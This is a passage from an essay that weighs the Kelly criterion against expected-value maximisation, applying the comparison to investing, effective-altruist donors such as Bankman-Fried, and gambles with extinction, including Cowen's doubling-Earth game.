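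He also objects to planning for the typical run. In 100 rounds of Shannon's game, 49 and 51 rises are each almost as likely as 50. The stockholder ends with four times her stake after 51 rises and a quarter of it after 49. The logarithms of these two multiples average zero, but the multiples themselves average 2.125. An investor could aim for the highest median instead, but if she always did this, she would ignore how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

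Demski had hoped that repeated betting would at least push people with other utility functions towards the Kelly criterion. He gave up that hope after reading the economist Jan Mossin's result that investors with power utility make the same choice in each round, however many rounds are left. Demski still considers Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because he thinks people's utility is roughly logarithmic in money.

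He grants one exception, the argument from competition, and writes that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time. That claim holds only with Bell and Cover's random stakes or a restriction on the opponent's strategies, as the example with 52% and 56% shows.

*Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* (2023), another LessWrong post, discusses the case for repetition more fully. Alice and Bob each have $100 and find casino games that double a stake with a probability of 60% and otherwise lose it. Alice can buy 100 one-dollar tickets that win or lose independently, so she can stake everything and expect to finish a round with close to $120. Bob can buy only one ticket per round, at any price he likes. If he stakes everything each time, his chance of having any money left after ten rounds is about 0.6%. According to the post, Alice should maximise expected value and Bob should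 bet Kelly, because only Alice can obtain the average.

The two games do differ, but a bettor doesn't need a different goal for each. A Kelly bettor in Alice's position would also stake almost everything, because her tickets are so well diversified. If Bob valued money linearly, he would bet everything every time and, as one commenter points out, would have no regrets after losing it all.

In the comments, the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the related objection that people can solve many finite games exactly by working backwards from the last round. In a coin-flipping game with 300 rounds and a cap on winnings, the strategy that maximises expected winnings sometimes differs wildly from Kelly, and Gwern says Kelly bettors earn substantially less. On this view, ordinary expected utility covers all these problems, and the Kelly criterion is a convenient shortcut for some of them.

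### Averages over time

The post about Alice and Bob draws on ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average across many people at one moment. Wealth in Shannon's game is not ergodic. Across a million people holding independent stocks, average wealth grows by 25% in a round, but each person's growth rate tends to zero over time. Peters argues that someone who lives through events in sequence should care about the average over time.

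In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters acknowledges that his criterion is mathematically equivalent to the log utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, but he justifies the logarithm differently. Bernoulli appealed to how people value money and was willing to accept a square root instead. Peters derives the logarithm from the way wealth multiplies over time, and he rejects the freedom to choose another function because people could use it to justify reckless bets.

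Demski finds this derivation ad hoc. Wealth itself has no useful time average in such a game, so Peters averages its growth instead, and Demski sees no proof that this is the only correct choice. Peters also has to treat each decision as an endlessly repeated game, which is easy for coin tosses but much less clear for most life decisions. The objection seems right, since a theorem shows that a stockholder's growth rate tends to zero, but concluding that Tom is wrong to hold the stock requires a further premise.

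Some experimental evidence supports Peters's account as a description of behaviour. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, people's choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and roughly linear utility when gambles added to it. This counts against the view that each person has a single fixed attitude to risk, but it is not evidence that people ought to choose this way.

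### The geometric expectation

An investor can also avoid the logarithm by maximising the geometric mean (or geometric expectation) of her wealth. This leads to the same choices as maximising expected log wealth, but the result is an amount of money, which is easier to interpret than a logarithm of money.

The geometric average also appears outside investing. In Nash bargaining, a standard way to divide the gains from a deal, the parties maximise the product of their gains. Forecasters who are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome also, in effect, maximise a geometric expectation.

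This makes the Kelly criterion look less like an arbitrary taste, but the other utility functions also correspond to averages in money. Tom's is the square of the expected square root, and Harriet's is the harmonic mean. For one round of Shannon's stock, they are 1.125 and 0.8. An investor still has to decide which average to maximise, and the geometric mean's usefulness in other fields is at most a weak reason to prefer it.

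### Is Kelly "objectively optimal"?

In *Investing is Compression*, Stiffelman (2026) goes further than most defenders of Kelly by calling it "the objectively optimal way to invest". He shows that expected log growth splits into three parts, and that an investor controls only one of them, a penalty for the mismatch between her portfolio and the true odds. In a race where she must bet all her money, she avoids the penalty by betting on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. This elegant result shows how to maximise growth, but it assumes that growth is the right thing to maximise.

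Stiffelman gives three reasons for maximising long-run growth. One is that the Kelly strategy maximises long-term wealth, but it maximises the growth rate of wealth, not the mean. Another is that it minimises the risk of ruin. A Kelly investor never stakes enough to lose everything, but investors who stake less also avoid ruin and are safer. After 100 rounds of Shannon's game, the half-and-half investor has a 4.4% chance of having less money than she started with. The chance is 0.6% for an investor who keeps a quarter of her money in the stock.

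He considers Bell and Cover's result the most important reason, and says it came too late for Samuelson's early papers. But Samuelson was still objecting more than twenty years after their first paper. At 89, he wrote in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money* that only people with log utility should maximise the geometric mean, and called seeking the best chance of winning the biggest lottery "a stupid desideratum". Bell and Cover had proved that Kelly is the right strategy for an investor who wants to do well relative to others, which was never Samuelson's goal.

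## Does the lesson carry over to charitable money and existential risk?

Donors disagree about whether to bet as cautiously as a Kelly investor or much more boldly. There is a similar disagreement about gambles with humanity's survival. Both debates rely mostly on the Kelly criterion and geometric growth. Shannon's example of a stock and cash rarely comes up in them, and nobody seems to have applied it to extinction.

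### Bankman-Fried's case for bigger bets

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, intended to give his fortune away. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes a 2020 Twitter thread in which Bankman-Fried described a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. Someone with $100,000 who followed the Kelly criterion would risk about $10,000 on it. Bankman-Fried said he would risk more like $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear" in money.

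The larger stake raises expected wealth from about $10 million to about $50 million. It is also less reckless than it sounds, because someone who repeatedly staked half her money on such a bet would still see it grow by 26% a bet in a typical long run, compared with 81% for the Kelly bettor. Her money would shrink only if she staked more than about 62% of it each time. But if value really were linear in money, Bankman-Fried should have staked the whole $100,000. He held half back because a donor who loses everything can't bet again.

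He thought charitable value was nearly linear in money because the world's problems are so large. In April 2022 he told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, that a donor could probably spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for the money. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

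FTX collapsed that November. *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) reports that 80,000 Hours withdrew its praise of Bankman-Fried and that he was sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers. Linear utility doesn't justify staking other people's money, so the fraud doesn't show whether he was right about risk. But Constantin thinks Bankman-Fried's beliefs showed in how he ran the business, which borrowed against its own token.

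### How fast do the returns to giving fall?

Constantin's main criticism is that large gifts have diminishing returns even when the problem is enormous. A few thousand dollars more for mosquito nets may buy proportionally more nets, but a billion dollars has to go to many different projects, and a sensible donor funds the best ones first. Bankman-Fried's foundation supported many small, new organisations, which can't use unlimited money by doing more of the same.

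She also accuses him of misunderstanding Kelly, whose rule comes from repeated betting and doesn't assume log utility. She is right about the rule's origin, but she then argues that staking everything maximises expected wealth only because of outcomes with zero probability. As one of her commenters points out, such outcomes add nothing to an expected value. After any finite number of bets, an unbroken winning streak is unlikely but possible, and it accounts for all of the all-in bettor's expected wealth. Donors with truly linear values therefore make no mathematical error by betting more than Kelly, so the important question is whether their values should be linear.

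Economists describe diminishing returns with a number, η. If total spending on a cause rises by 1%, the value of the next dollar falls by about η%. Linear value means η = 0, and logarithmic value means η = 1. The table shows what share of a cause's total funding its donors should jointly stake on a double-or-nothing bet.

| η | 51% chance of winning | 60% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | 100% |
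| 0.38 | 5% | 49% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |

Even a slight curve in the value of money makes a large difference when the odds are close to even. Consider a charity whose annual budget is a tenth of all the money in its field. If value is logarithmic and the charity must stake either its whole budget or none of it, it should accept the bet with a 60% chance of winning and refuse it with a 51% chance.

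The figure of 0.38 is an estimate for the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends most highly. An employee of the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it when commenting on Phil Trammell's essay *Against much financial risk tolerance*. Trammell thinks donors should be about as cautious as ordinary investors, for whom estimates of η are usually well above 1. He objects that the 0.38 estimate holds everyone else's spending fixed. When markets fall, other donors have less to give and the poor may have less to spend, so a dollar does more good just when a risky portfolio is worth less. The employee doubts that this matters much from year to year, because foreign aid and subsistence farming hardly follow the stock market. Trammell concedes that the link might be weak, but neither of them defends η = 0.

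### One donor in a shared pool

The value of money can be nearly linear for a small donor even when it isn't for the cause as a whole. Suppose a group of causes draws on $10 billion, and the good done is logarithmic in the total. On a 51% double-or-nothing bet, the Kelly stake for the whole pool is 2%, or $200 million. If only one donor can take the bet, and she has $100 million, she can reasonably stake all of it. Her expected profit is $2 million, and the extra risk to the pool offsets only about $500,000 of that.

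This stops working once other donors take the same bet. If two such donors stake everything on one coin, the pool as a whole is betting the Kelly stake. With four, the bet does no good on balance, and with five it does harm. If a hundred donors of this size own the whole pool and all back the same coin, there is a 49% chance that the causes get nothing. But if each donor bets on a separate coin, the pool ends up at $10.2 billion on average, with a standard deviation of about $1 billion, so all of them can safely stake everything.

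Trammell illustrates the point with a billionaire who divides his savings among 1,000 managers. If the best portfolio for him is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, each manager should hold that mix. A manager who put her whole million into stocks because it was only a thousandth of the total would forget that the other 999 could reason the same way.

He does allow that a small donor should accept risks specific to her, such as those of founding a company. But start-ups also tend to rise and fall with the market. He argues that if some donors hold start-ups, the others should invest especially cautiously to compensate.

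According to 80,000 Hours, Bankman-Fried had become the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is among the most urgent priorities. In his thread he compared his wealth with the wrong total, the trillions that solving the world's problems would cost. If value is logarithmic in spending, the relevant total is the money already going to those problems, because that determines how good the remaining opportunities are.

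In the year FTX failed, cryptocurrencies crashed and the shares of Meta and Asana lost most of their value. Trammell thinks this was not entirely a coincidence. A donor who had kept her money in safe bonds could have done much more good with it afterwards.

The movement's money is now heavily exposed to AI companies. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders at about $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly four times the estimated wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had long been one of the movement's main funders. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, gives a later valuation of $965 billion and warns that if AI valuations crashed, most of the movement's funding would crash at once, just when each remaining dollar would do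 the most good.

Donors can apply Shannon's remedy by selling part of a volatile holding, keeping the proceeds in something safe and restoring the split as prices move, subject to rules on when staff may sell. At ordinary volatilities, rebalancing adds little growth (σ²/8), so the main benefit is keeping the holding from drifting up to a size that the causes can't afford to lose.

### Doubling the Earth or losing it

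In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen posed a much starker gamble to Bankman-Fried, with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing. Bankman-Fried asked to assume that the Earths couldn't affect each other, so that a second one would really double the value. Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead "into an enormously valuable existence".

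Ten rounds raise the expected number of Earths by 22%, since 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22. The chance that anything survives is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840, and in that case there are 1,024 Earths.

Each further round raises the expected value by 2%, so a player who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop. But if she never stops, she loses everything with probability one. She has no best plan for the whole game, because stopping one round later always gives a higher expected value.

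A Kelly bettor has the opposite problem. She refuses any chance of total loss, however small the chance and however large the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If she applied this rule to civilisation, she couldn't rank her options, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk of extinction and so has a geometric mean of zero.

### The argument from ergodicity

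Some writers sympathetic to longtermism conclude that expected value is the wrong tool for repeated gambles with survival. Drawing on ergodicity economics, they would keep it for one-off choices and for gains that add up. When a gamble recurs and its gains and losses multiply, they would ask what happens to a single world over time. Cowen once offered the philosopher William MacAskill a game of 200 rounds, each with a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending it. If 500 worlds played, about one would be expected to survive 59 rounds. A given world's chance of surviving all 200 is about one in 1.4 billion.

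Their practical worry is that some grants might backfire. Suppose funders pay laboratories to find or create dangerous viruses so that vaccines are ready before a pandemic starts. One such grant might look good in expectation, but if the funders make them every year, the chance of a leak grows, and they could raise the risk they set out to lower.

That is a good reason to evaluate the programme as a whole, but it doesn't require a new theory of choice. The estimate for each grant should include its chance of a leak, and the estimate for the programme should include the accumulated chance. Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, objects that ergodicity economists often treat expected utility as if it applied only to static problems. Someone who valued worlds linearly could look at all 200 rounds of the game in advance and still choose to play, because the one-in-1.4-billion outcome contains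 2²⁰⁰ times the happiness. To refuse, she needs a reason to value that outcome less, and the number of rounds isn't one, although it makes her choice look more alarming.

### Can a civilisation bet a fraction of itself?

Some arguments about AI also draw on Kelly's warning against betting everything. On this view, most technologies are good bets because their failures are limited. People can recover from a nuclear accident or a harmful medicine and try again. But developing a technology that could destroy the world stakes the whole bankroll, which a Kelly bettor wouldn't do at any odds. If ten such technologies each had an even chance of bringing great abundance or killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving all ten would be one in 1,024.

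Critics answer that Kelly's rule doesn't refute expected value, and they also question the odds. Ten such technologies with a 1% risk each would leave humanity about a 90% chance of survival. Others object that AI research consists of many separate projects, so people can make small bets, watch the results and slow down if things go badly. Holding back might also be a gamble, if AI could help against other dangers.

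The reply about small bets works for failures that people survive and learn from. But if any one project could kill everyone, splitting the research into a thousand projects would still put everyone's lives at stake in each one.

Shannon's investor is much safer, because her stock never falls to zero and she always has half her money outside it. That reserve would protect her even if the stock could become worthless. Suppose that in each round it has a 50% chance of doubling, a 49% chance of halving and a 1% chance of becoming worthless, and that she can replace a worthless stock with a new one of the same kind. Her growth rate falls only from 0.059 to about 0.055, because she loses half her money when the stock becomes worthless and can start again with the rest. Someone who holds only the stock has a 37% chance of having any money left after 100 rounds.

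Humanity has no reserve like Shannon's cash while everyone lives on one planet and faces the same catastrophes, and no one would be left to rebalance after a total loss. A self-sufficient settlement elsewhere would be closer to such a reserve, but only against disasters that couldn't reach it.

A thought experiment from the debate about donors shows the value of being able to divide the stake. All 1,024 people in a village have a fatal parasite, and a donor has one gold coin, enough to cure one of them. The pharmacist offers her a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, as often as she likes. If she must stake everything each time, she has a one in 840 chance of saving the whole village. This is slightly better for each villager than the one in 1,024 chance of being the person she cures without betting. But if she can change her coin for a hundred small ones and bet them one at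 a time, she has a 98% chance of saving everyone, provided the villagers live long enough for her to make the bets, which number about five million on average.

Cowen's game has repeated rounds but doesn't let the player bet only part of the stake. A real gamble on a dangerous technology might happen only once, in which case theorems about long-run growth have little bearing on it.

### What expected value already counts

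Maximising expected value is enough to rule out most real gambles with extinction, without the Kelly criterion. Suppose that a technology would double the good in the present century but carries a 1% risk of extinction. If humanity could otherwise expect a thousand more centuries as good as this one, the expected loss is ten centuries' worth of good and the expected gain is about one, so a maximiser of expected value should refuse. She would get this wrong only if she left the future out of her calculation. The ergodicity argument for longtermists emphasises this same loss, which provides most of the reason to refuse even without considering ergodicity.

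This reply doesn't work against Cowen's game, because he stipulates that a win doubles everything, including the future. The reply also depends on the future being good. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew considers decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He argues that, on longtermist assumptions about value, the usual longtermist projects are not the right choice under these theories, and hastening extinction sometimes is. Aversion to risk can count against survival if some possible futures are worse than no future.

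Expected value also supports projects that will probably fail, which a cautious donor may find just as hard to accept. Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, defends choosing a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one life for certain. If you are indifferent between saving any given number of people and a coin flip that saves either twice as many or nobody, then applying this seven times makes saving one life for certain equivalent to a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better because it is more likely to succeed and would save more people. He thinks a career spent working against a 1% existential risk can be worthwhile for the same reason, although it will most likely make no difference.

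A similar chain of reasoning leads from one round of Cowen's game to ten. Carlsmith acknowledges that if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, this kind of reasoning ends in fanaticism, where a tiny chance of something good enough outweighs any certain benefit. This is one reason he is interested in utility functions with an upper bound. A bound would also stop Cowen's game, because no prize can justify another round once the player's worlds are worth more than 51% of the maximum.

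Another of his arguments for the long shot separates rescue from gambling more clearly. If 1,000 people are drowning, saving one at random gives each a 0.1% chance of living, while a 1% chance of saving them all gives each a 1% chance, so they would all want you to take the risk. In Cowen's game, by contrast, everyone alive goes from certain survival to a 51% chance of survival, and the benefits of winning go to people on an Earth that wouldn't otherwise exist.
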